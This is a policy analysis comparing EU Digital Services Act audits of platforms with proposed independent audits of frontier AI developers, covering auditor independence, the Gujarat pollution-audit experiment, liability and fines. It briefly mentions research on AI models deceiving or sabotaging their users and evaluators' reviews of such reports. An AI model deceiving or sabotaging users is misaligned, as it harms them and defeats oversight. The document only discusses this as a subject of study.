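Article 34 requires platforms to assess their systemic risks "diligently", and Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Neither article sets a numerical threshold or a fixed test. The Commission's audit regulation requires auditors to analyse whether the platform identified its risks diligently and whether its measures are effective. That wording calls for something close to an adequacy review.

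Most auditors carried out something closer to a compliance audit. For YouTube, EY inspected the criteria and thresholds that Google used to score each risk, and the reasons Google gave for them. Holznagel could not tell whether EY had ever questioned those criteria or judged the risks itself. A platform must also assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. In the first audits of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when this duty applies, but did not determine whether any feature launched that year had needed such an assessment.

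The results reflect how hard the duties are to measure. In 2025, auditors gave 87 percent of services a positive conclusion without comments on keeping the documents behind their risk assessments. Only 32 percent received one on assessing the risks, and 30 percent on reducing them. Most of the others received a positive conclusion with comments, in which auditors typically asked for better documentation.

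#### Companies that define their own test

Auditors often let the platform decide what the law meant. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and in its report on Facebook, EY let Meta define ambiguous terms. The DSA requires platforms to decide certain complaints in a "timely" way, which Meta defined as within 72 hours. Platforms must also suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content, which Meta defined as seven or more violations in a year. EY used these definitions without explaining whether they were good enough.

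Holznagel argues that, as a result, the audit checks whether the company complies with its own reading of the law rather than with the law itself. His example is Article 38, which requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not preserve a user's choice of that feed, but EY did not mention the problem.

In the auditors' defence, there was no official standard, so an auditor who rejected Meta's 72 hours would have had to invent another number. Holznagel accepts that such judgments would make audits more subjective, but sees this as an advantage because competing interpretations could help regulators and companies settle what diligence requires. That would work only if auditors published their reasoning, and both he and Albert found the reports vague about what auditors had done.

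Recommender systems are the biggest omission. They strongly influence which posts spread, and under the law, auditors should be able to examine them. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems, though EY did compare YouTube's code with Google's public description of the main factors in its recommendations.

#### FTI's audit of X

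FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give a negative conclusion on the risk duties. Its audit of X, published in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), found that X had not assessed the risks of each recommender system, had no measure of whether its safeguards worked, and relied on users to state their age truthfully. X also left some borderline posts online but limited how many people saw them. It listed this policy only as a safeguard, and FTI told it to assess the policy as a possible source of risk too.

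FTI also found that X's compliance staff had trouble asserting their authority, and it saw too little evidence that top management took an active part in decisions about risk. The audit suggests that an outsider can judge how much authority compliance staff have, as Illinois auditors will have to. However, FTI reported that X's claims of commercial and legal privilege had reduced the evidence in some areas.

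FTI has taken a similar approach to Pornhub. In its latest risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to verify every user's age, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

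### Declining to judge duties under investigation

In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no conclusion on the main risk duties because the Commission was investigating those companies. For Facebook, EY left out 14 provisions in total. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to give no conclusion in many such cases because the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor had not seen. Albert thinks auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

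Article 37 does not expressly allow an auditor to skip assessing a duty because of an investigation. Holznagel adds that EY could not blame a lack of cooperation, because it reported that Meta had cooperated fully. His criticism seems right. Auditors never see all the evidence that might exist, and reasonable assurance does not require them to. A regulator's suspicion is also a good reason to test more. However, the Commission had not formally objected to the practice by the end of 2025.

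FTI ignored the industry's advice, and X's response shows how a platform can get around a critical auditor. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the risk duties, arguing that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the coalition. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including the main risk duties. The switch was legal because the DSA sets a maximum term for auditors but no minimum.

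### The audits compared with the Commission's decisions

On December 5, 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, ordering X to pay €120 million for three breaches. According to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026), one was the paid blue checkmark, which deceived users and exposed them to impersonation scams. Another was X's public database of advertisements, which was not transparent enough and did not work reliably. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that the third breach was obstructing researchers who wanted access to public data.

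Larger penalties followed in 2026. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes a risk assessment that relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu's own service. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that AliExpress received a €550 million fine in July, the largest so far, for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products.

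The Commission also told TikTok in November to change a feed it considered harmful, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, the Commission accuses Meta of poorly assessing and reducing the risk of scam advertisements. Meta can still contest this preliminary finding.

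| Commission action | What the auditors had concluded on the same subject |
|---|---|
| X: deceptive checkmark | FTI, 2024: controls against deceptive design were insufficient. BDO, 2025: no conclusion |
| X: advertising database | FTI, 2024: compliant, with suggestions for easier searching. BDO, 2025: no conclusion |
| X: researchers' access to public data | FTI, 2024: its summary discusses only other kinds of data access. BDO, 2025: no conclusion |
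| Temu: generic risk assessment | No audit published by December 2025 |
| AliExpress: illegal products | KPMG, 2024: no conclusion on the main risk duties |
| TikTok: harmful feed | KPMG, 2024: no conclusion on the main risk duties, and no opinion on the design of algorithms |
| Meta: scam advertisements (preliminary) | EY, 2024: no conclusion on the main risk duties |

The audits gave the public little warning of these breaches. FTI found that X had no proper process for detecting deceptive design, but its summary does not mention the checkmark. FTI also approved the advertising database about six weeks after the Commission had announced a preliminary finding against it. Even a comparatively critical auditor can therefore miss a breach. X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*,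 so the judges may still agree with FTI about the database.

However, the table cannot show whether auditors would have found the breaches if they had tried, because they gave no conclusion on many of these duties while the Commission was investigating them. It also covers only companies that the Commission chose to pursue, and nobody knows how many of the positive conclusions elsewhere would be upheld in a similar investigation.

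The Temu case suggests that auditors could do more even without a fixed benchmark, because they can still see when a company's risk assessment contains almost no data about the company. An auditor could also have detected the alleged failure at Meta by comparing one year's assessment with the next. The Commission says the risk of scam advertisements stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen insists that risk assessments are not "box-ticking exercises" (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*), so auditors who only confirm that an assessment exists are applying a lower standard than the regulator does.

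The €200m fine changed Temu's risk assessment more than any audit had. In October 2026 the Commission accepted a plan under which Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform and use reliable metrics to check whether its measures work (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026).

### What would carry over to frontier AI developers

The requirement that a platform publicly answer its auditor is worth copying. Outsiders know that X rejected FTI's recommendations, and why, because X had to publish its answer. The Illinois act does not require a developer to answer its auditor.

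Separate conclusions on each duty would also help, but the rule that one failure decides the overall opinion would not. Under that rule, a developer that published one document late would get the same overall result as one that released a dangerous model without its promised filter. The Illinois test of substantial compliance lets the auditor distinguish between the two.

Auditing compliance with a frontier framework should be easier than auditing compliance with Article 34 if the framework contains figures to check, such as the 95 percent filter in the earlier example. An adequacy review would have the same problem as the DSA audits. A reviewer who treated the 60 percent threshold as EY treated YouTube's scoring would confirm only that the developer had written down a reason for choosing 60.

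Official guidance can reduce that problem. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir report that most platforms compare their practices with these guidelines in their 2026 risk assessments. The guidelines are not binding, but auditors can work from them instead of the company's own definitions. Equivalent guidance for dangerous model capabilities would be harder to write because the evidence is newer and some of it is too sensitive to publish.

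Several differences make the DSA a weaker model for frontier AI:

- **Fewer companies.** In 2025, auditors gave no conclusion on the duty to assess risks for 18 percent of services, which still left most of the industry covered. If auditors of frontier developers also stopped work whenever a regulator stepped in, investigations of just OpenAI and Anthropic would remove a large part of the evidence. A law should therefore state that an investigation does not excuse the auditor.
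- **Secret models.** Campaigners caught the problem with Facebook's feed because anyone can open the app and change the setting. Nobody outside a developer can do this with a model that only employees use. Weak audits would be much harder to detect, so the auditor's description of its methods and evidence would matter more than it does under the DSA.
- **Faster change.** BDO's audit of X began with conduct from August 2024, and X published it in late November 2025, so the oldest events were 15 months old. That delay is tolerable for a review of who has authority over risk decisions. For a frontier model, the public might be reading about a system that the company had already replaced.

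The DSA partly addresses fast change by requiring platforms to do an extra risk assessment before launching a major new feature. A similar duty before a major model release would make sense, but the auditor would have to be willing to conclude that a particular release should have triggered an assessment. The first DSA auditors avoided making that judgement about new features.

OpenAI will soon undergo these audits. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026, and the additional duties apply from the end of December, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. If ChatGPT follows the same timetable as earlier services, its first audit would become public around early 2028, shortly after the Illinois audit duty begins. The DSA auditor will examine risks that ChatGPT creates for people in the EU,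 including threats to public security and health. The auditor could therefore ask whether OpenAI has assessed the risk that ChatGPT could help someone work with a deadly virus. Models that OpenAI uses only in-house would normally fall outside the audit.

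## Who may audit, who pays, and who is liable for a bad audit

X could replace a critical auditor with one that declined to judge the disputed duties because the Digital Services Act lets each platform choose its own auditor. The AI laws and proposals leave the choice to the company too, and mainly differ in how they limit it:

| Law or scheme | Who may do the review | Ties that disqualify a reviewer |
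|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Left to state regulations | Left to state regulations |
| Illinois act | A firm with "demonstrated competence" | Financial interest; fee tied to the result |
| S. 10373, New York (pending) | Any verifier at first; accredited ones from 2029 | Affiliation; financial stake; fee tied to the result |
| SB 813, California (optional reviews) | Bodies designated by the state | Operational or management dependence; fee tied to the result |
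| AB 1405, California | Registered auditors from 2029 | Any relationship likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | Bodies with a federal licence | Dependence on the AI industry |
| White House accord | An "auditor or evaluator" | None specified, beyond being independent |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators who know the risk and have tested models | Financial, operational or management dependence |
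| Digital Services Act | Firms with proven expertise in risk management | Related services within 12 months; over ten years in a row; fee tied to the result |

These rules exclude auditors who own shares in the developer or earn a bonus for a clean report, but most do little about auditors who hope the developer will hire them again next year.

### Too few experts, and most of them have ties

People who understand frontier safety have often worked for a developer, sold it services or depended on it for access to models. Brundage and colleagues note that many of them own shares in frontier companies, and that former employees of private companies can't easily sell theirs at short notice. Excluding all of these people could leave too few auditors. Large accounting firms are less dependent on AI companies, since no single one provides much of their income, but few of their staff could judge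 whether a virus test measures real danger.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the lead auditor would own no shares in the audited company and everyone else on the team would disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left the company could still do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor. Brundage and colleagues admit that the lead auditor might then be a front for the subcontractor who does the real work.

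Independence rules from other industries also fit this market badly. Auditors elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of their yearly fees. If a specialist firm's only clients were the six signatories of the White House accord and all paid the same, each would provide almost 17 percent of its fees. The firm would exceed both limits, while a global accounting firm would easily stay below them. Brundage and colleagues therefore think AI may need a higher limit.

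Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for a reason unrelated to developers' money: their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. The rules in the table don't clearly cover such ties. But an official who distrusts the movement could use a licensing scheme to keep its members out, which would further shrink the pool of experts.

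The pool of potential auditors is already small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff.

Demand is growing faster than those numbers suggest. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits. The most demanding US proposal is a Massachusetts bill. It would require a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, according to Irwin (2026) in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*. Each developer would have four reviews a year.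 If each review occupied ten people for two months, six developers would need 40 full-time reviewers, about as many people as METR employs.

The shortage of specialists matters most for adequacy reviews. An Illinois audit needs fewer of them, because an ordinary auditor can check whether the risk officer signed before a release. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes him as saying that a role missing from the audit team "can't be audited". If he is right, few organisations could review a frontier developer alone.

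### What each kind of reviewer lacks

Several kinds of organisation already do part of this work:

- **Specialist evaluators** such as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio know the models best, but each covers a limited range of subjects. Apollo concentrates on deception, for example, and SecureBio on biological risks. They have much less practice in auditing a company's decisions.
- **Security assessors** such as Schellman have long experience of checking whether companies follow written controls. Protecting model weights and testing filters against determined attackers are newer problems for them.
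- **Accounting firms** have staff, procedures and experience of broad risk audits under the Digital Services Act. But EY, KPMG and Deloitte gave no opinion there on the design of algorithms, and frontier models are harder to assess than a feed.
- **Government institutes** don't need developers' fees, but they mostly test models and have not generally audited companies.

As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. The closest examples were narrower reviews by METR, which had examined the methods and evidence behind an Anthropic report on the risk of its models sabotaging their users, and had read an unredacted safety document to judge whether the public version's redactions were reasonable.

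METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should describe its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. Confidentiality agreements covered all of that work, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

METR's later work shows how a developer can support a reviewer without paying a fee. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of AI processing, on credits that OpenAI paid for. The inquiry examined OpenAI's agent. The credits are not evidence that METR softened its findings, and METR might have been unable to investigate without them. But a ban on fees tied to the result would not cover this kind of help, and it is unclear whether "financial interest" in the Illinois act would.

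Closer access can also weaken independence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. Chiodo agrees that auditors need access to people more than to documents, but expects evaluators based at a company to make friends there and become reluctant to criticise it. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko the plan was a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators would reduce that risk but would require more of them.

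A consortium could combine these strengths, with an accounting firm checking approvals and a specialist testing the filter. It would not solve the payment problem, because the developer would still choose the consortium.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many plants there must hire an auditor every year to measure what they release into the air and water. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

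Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the existing rules looked strict in other ways. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a certificate that the regulator renewed every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

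The researchers left 240 plants under this system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
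- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the researchers also backchecked a sample of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let them compare the two groups:

| Result | Plant chose and paid | Reformed system |
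|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust and soot readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust and soot readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot, while the backchecks found that 59 percent did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not end them, as the remaining gap between 39 and 14 percent shows.

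Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Their operators had good reason to fear accurate reports, because the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the plants at least once in the year before the study.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported higher pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had chosen them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

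The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes support one another. For example, a higher fee alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

### What the experiment implies for AI audits

Gujarat had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and a threat of decertification, and its audits were still unreliable. A legislature that added only accreditation to the Illinois act would create much the same system. Frontier auditors may behave better, since they have valuable reputations and the public will see at least a redacted report. But outsiders will rarely discover that a report was wrong, so a lenient auditor might keep its good reputation for a long time.

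An Illinois agency could fairly easily copy the practice of assigning auditors. It could keep a list of qualified firms, remove those with ties to the developer, and pick one of the rest at random. If the list were very short, sometimes only one firm would be eligible, but the developer still couldn't reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

A central pool would also be practical. The Illinois act already requires large frontier developers to pay the state a share of the cost of administering it. Legislators could amend the act to add auditors' fees to that charge.

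Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, an industry levy and business customers. They see promise in insurers because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. That argument works better for ordinary business losses than for catastrophes, which insurers have little data to price. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that insurance suits the most uncertain risks. They don't recommend a single model, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. None of the rules in the table prevents the developer from paying its own auditor.

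Backchecks would be the hardest part to copy. A second auditor could reopen a few release files and compare the dates, as the engineers repeated readings in Gujarat. But on matters of judgement, such as whether a 60 percent threshold is safe, paying for accuracy would only reward auditors for guessing what the second reviewer would think. It would make more sense to pay for accuracy only on facts that someone else can check.

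The usual terms for auditors make it hard to see how unusual the Gujarat reform was. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, defines a "second party" auditor as one that has a contract with the company it audits, and a "third party" auditor as one that doesn't, for example because a government appointed it. The Illinois act calls its auditor a third party, but it is a second party by this definition.

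### Accrediting firms, certifying people and keeping registers

Groves and colleagues distinguish accreditation, which recognises an organisation's competence, from certification, which recognises an individual's skills. For the virus commitment, a certificate might show that a reviewer understands tests of biological knowledge, while accreditation might show that the reviewer's firm keeps proper records and handles conflicts of interest. A public register can be useful even without a test of competence if it discloses who owns a firm and which developers pay it, but California's new register does not disclose that much.

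The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers three ways to improve the quality of AI auditing and similar services:

1. Certify or register individual professionals. Certification usually follows training, while registration checks a person's existing skills against a professional standard.
2. Certify particular methods, such as a procedure for testing an AI system for bias.
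3. Accredit whole firms.

The government chose to start with individuals. It judged the market too immature for accreditation, because firms offer such different services that one set of requirements would be hard to write. Certifying methods could falsely suggest that experts agree, discourage firms from updating them, and be slow. The roadmap cites a certification scheme for cybersecurity products that took six months to a year on average, and a frontier developer might release several new models in that time.

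Even certifying individuals will take time. The government is bringing together professional bodies and others to first write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need, and then design a certificate or register. The government suggests starting with auditors because their work is relatively well established.

The UK has an estimated 12,500 people working in AI assurance, far more than the few hundred frontier specialists Brundage and colleagues counted. A general certificate could help some of them move into frontier work, but it would not show that they can assess a safeguard against biological weapons.

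Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialties, which would help with this. They interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience. The interviewees disagreed about who should issue certificates, and some worried that certification would not make audits much better. Fifteen people are too few to represent a profession, but their disagreement suggests that an agency could struggle to write licensing rules within the 180 days the FRONTIER Act would allow.

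Brundage and colleagues would add specialist endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity and let people without accreditation do limited technical tasks. They also want to train academics, many of whom have the necessary skills and no stake in a developer. Training academics is probably the quickest way to enlarge the pool of auditors without drawing on developers' staff.

Accreditation can exclude incompetent firms and give an agency a way to punish dishonest ones by revoking it, but auditors still have a reason to please their clients. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks of the White House accord, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms.

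### Liability for a bad audit

Suppose an auditor reports that the developer in the example kept its virus commitment, but the auditor never opened the logs, which show that the developer's filter stops only 80 percent of dangerous requests. The state later fines the developer, and someone uses the model to make people ill. The developer, the victims and the state might each want to hold the auditor responsible.

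The developer could sue the auditor for breach of contract or negligence, as companies can sue their financial auditors. The developer's contract with the auditor might limit the damages. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does not consider a listed company's financial auditor independent if the company has agreed to free the auditor from liability for negligence. The Illinois act has no such express rule.

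A developer might also sue over a critical audit made in good faith. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company suing because such an audit lowered its share price. Even a weak lawsuit could ruin a small non-profit auditor.

Outsiders have had mixed success in suing financial auditors. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender who had relied on a careless audit could not sue the auditors for negligence, although it could sue for fraud. The judges feared that one mistake could expose auditors to claims of unlimited size from an unlimited number of people. Investors in a public share offering have stronger rights. Under the Securities Act of 1933, an auditor can be liable for a serious misstatement in accounts it certified unless it shows that it investigated reasonably.

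Those cases concern lost money, and courts are often more willing to hear claims about physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher whose magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. She said she had relied on the seal. A hospital's patients might make a similar argument if the hospital had bought an AI system because of a favourable audit.

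Victims of a released virus would have a harder case. They would probably never have read the audit, and they would have to show that a careful audit would have prevented the attack. An Illinois audit might come months after the model's release, and the auditor has no power to withdraw the model.

Liability could also depend on the type of auditor. Illinois law generally protects licensed accountants from negligence claims by non-clients, unless the accountant knew that the client mainly wanted the work to benefit or influence the person suing. If courts applied that protection to AI audits, an accounting firm would face less liability risk than a specialist laboratory doing the same job.

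The state can punish bad financial auditors directly. Since 2002, a non-profit oversight board has decided who may audit US public companies, and it can investigate and fine auditors. AI laws have much weaker controls on auditors. Under SB 1047, auditors would have faced fines for deliberate or reckless misrepresentation, while California's new laws rely mainly on removing auditors from the register or ending their designation. The Illinois act sets no penalties for auditors, but it preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so an Illinois auditor could still be sued for fraud or negligence. The reported terms of the White House accord don't cover auditor penalties or liability.

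More liability would give auditors a reason to open the filter logs, but it could also drive them out of the market. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million for a review and has a 1 in 500 chance of having to pay $1 billion in damages. The expected cost is $2 million, as much as the entire fee. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might reasonably refuse to review the riskiest systems, where outside scrutiny is most valuable.

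Unlimited liability would not help victims much either. A non-profit with 30 employees could never pay $1 billion, so it would go bankrupt and most victims would receive almost nothing. Large accounting firms with plenty of insurance and little expertise in frontier AI would be best able to stay in the market.

Brundage and colleagues propose a limited safe harbour, which would legally protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. They limit it because unconditional protection might leave victims unable to recover damages from either the auditor or the developer. SB 813's original shield for developers of certified models nearly created that gap.

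A safe harbour also depends on auditors agreeing on best practice, which they have not yet done for frontier AI. Until they do, legislators could protect honest findings from developers' lawsuits, cap damages for ordinary negligence and require auditors to carry insurance up to the cap. Damages would be uncapped for auditors who lied or were reckless. Insurers would then have their own reason to check whether auditors had examined the logs.

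## What follows an adverse audit finding under each law

Suppose an auditor opens the logs and finds a clear breach. The developer earned $20 billion last year. Its framework requires the virus test before employees start using a new model, but on March 1, 2028, managers gave them an untested model. Staff ran the test 60 days later. The model scored below the threshold, and the lapse hurt no one.

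This comparison assumes that SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act had both become law. The developer spent $500 million on computing to train the model, and this is its first violation. It is large enough to need a licensed IVO under the FRONTIER Act, has signed the EU Code, and runs a chatbot that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

### Who learns of the skipped test

| Law | Who learns of it, and in what form | When | How long the record lasts | Must the developer fix the cause? |
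|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The public and the Attorney General, in a redacted report; the Attorney General in full on request | No deadline for publishing the report | While the model is publicly available, plus five years | Only if a court orders it |
| Illinois act | The public, the Attorney General and the emergency management agency, in a redacted report | Within 30 days after the developer receives the report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus five years | No; the auditor can only recommend |
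| FRONTIER Act | The public, in redacted reports; the Under Secretary in full | The Under Secretary gets the IVO's report when the developer does; the public within 30 days | Compliance audit: as in Illinois. IVO's report: at least five years | It must answer the IVO within 14 days, and a court can order compliance |
| EU AI Act and Code | The developer, in its own assessment of its framework; the AI Office if it asks | At least every 12 months once a model is on the market | At least ten years | It must plan a remedy if the lapse could recur |
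| DSA | Probably nobody, since the audit covers the chatbot and not models used in-house | – | – | – |

California's SB 1047 would probably have given officials the earliest warning, through a signed statement to the Attorney General rather than through the audit. The statement would have been due within 30 days of a model's first in-house use and had to include the outcome of the developer's risk assessment. By March 31, the signing officer would have had to either omit the virus result or make one up.

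Illinois similarly requires developers to send its emergency management agency a summary of "any assessment" of in-house risks, normally every three months. A developer that skips a test has no result to summarise, so officials might not notice the omission until the audit report arrives, possibly in 2029.

In Europe, the developer would record the lapse in its own assessment under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The duty to notify the AI Office does not mention this assessment, so the Office would have to know to request it. Signatories must keep their risk-management records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which would give the Office ample time to make the request.

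If the developer had instead added the model to its chatbot without the risk assessment that the DSA requires before a critical new feature is launched, an auditor could give a negative conclusion. The developer would then have to publish that conclusion with a reply within three months.

### The largest fine in each case

An auditor's finding would not by itself lead to a fine under any of the five laws. Officials would have to start a case and prove the breach. The table shows the most they could then obtain, excluding damages, legal costs and penalties for defying a later order.

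| Law | Calculation | Highest fine, if the rule applies | Share of yearly revenue | Does it apply to this lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 10% of $500 million in computing | $50 million | 0.25% | No, without harm or an imminent threat |
| Illinois act | Flat maximum | $1 million | 0.005% | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million × 60 days | $60 million | 0.3% | Yes, if the violation lasted until staff ran the test |
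| EU AI Act | 3% of $20 billion | $600 million | 3% | Uncertain for in-house use |
| DSA | 6% of $20 billion | $1.2 billion | 6% | No |

The two rules that base penalties on a percentage of revenue have by far the highest maximum penalties, but they fit this fault poorly. The DSA normally doesn't cover models that only employees use.

A fine is less certain under the AI Act. Besides the full assessment before release, the Code calls for lighter tests at earlier points that the developer chooses. The developer in the example chose in-house use as one of those points, so it broke its commitment under the Code. But the Commission can fine it only for breaking the Act, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers research and testing inside a company. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must also show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which should be easy if the developer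 ignored a rule it wrote itself.

Concealing a lapse might be easier to punish than the lapse itself. Article 101 allows the same 3 percent fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request for information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for such failures, but the official text contains no lower tier.

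Under SB 1047, the fine for the same conduct by managers would have depended on luck. If the untested model had turned out to be dangerous, the Attorney General could have argued that the violation was an imminent threat to public safety and asked for up to $50 million. Because the model scored below the threshold, the maximum fine would have been zero.

The fine under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, depends on how long a court finds the violation lasted, because each day it continues counts as a separate violation. The Attorney General would argue that it continued until staff ran the test. The developer would reply that it was complete on March 1, which would limit the fine to $1 million. If the court accepted the Attorney General's argument, a developer that discovered its own mistake would have a good reason to run the test that day, a reason that Illinois's flat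 maximum does not provide.

The Illinois total could be higher if the developer had also announced that it tests every model before in-house use, because Illinois law makes a materially false statement about compliance a separate violation. If a court treated the announcement as a later violation, it could add up to $3 million, for a total of up to $4 million.

### Getting the fault fixed

A fine does not fix the procedure that let managers distribute an untested model. A simple fix would be software that blocks access to a model until someone enters its test result.

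The Illinois penalty section provides only for fines and does not mention court orders to comply. SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act both provide for injunctions. The federal Under Secretary could also order an extra review to check whether the developer had carried out its IVO's recommendations.

The EU's power to order corrective measures is narrower than its power to fine. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it does not name Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission could demand safeguards only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A model that had just scored below the threshold would probably not cause such concern.

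The AI Office would probably start with technical talks with the developer. The European Commission describes such talks as its preferred first step and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. If the case went further and raised a systemic risk, the developer could offer to change its procedure, and the Commission could make that commitment binding and close the case.

### When officials see only the redacted report

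An Illinois official might receive something like this:

> Before employees began using [redacted] on [redacted], staff did not complete [redacted]. The developer attributes this to [redacted].

The official would know that a deviation had occurred, but not that it concerned viruses or lasted 60 days. The Attorney General needs those facts to decide whether a lawsuit is worthwhile, because the fine depends on severity.

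Some of these redactions would be hard to defend, since the date employees got access is unlikely to be a trade secret. But the act has no procedure for challenging a redaction, so an official who doubted one might have to go to court.

The FRONTIER Act would handle redactions better by letting federal or participating state attorneys general challenge one in the public version of an IVO's report. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether the redaction was justified, and could read the unredacted report in private before deciding.

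Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping parts of a report secret even from officials. A passage explaining how to get past a virus filter could do great damage if it leaked from a government office. But officials could read such passages on the developer's premises, as Illinois auditors may have to.

### A frank report as evidence against the developer

Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on audits, warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. The Illinois Attorney General could use an adverse finding to help prove that the developer failed to follow its framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the Illinois act, but someone injured by a later model could cite the report in a negligence case to show that managers knew their controls were weak.

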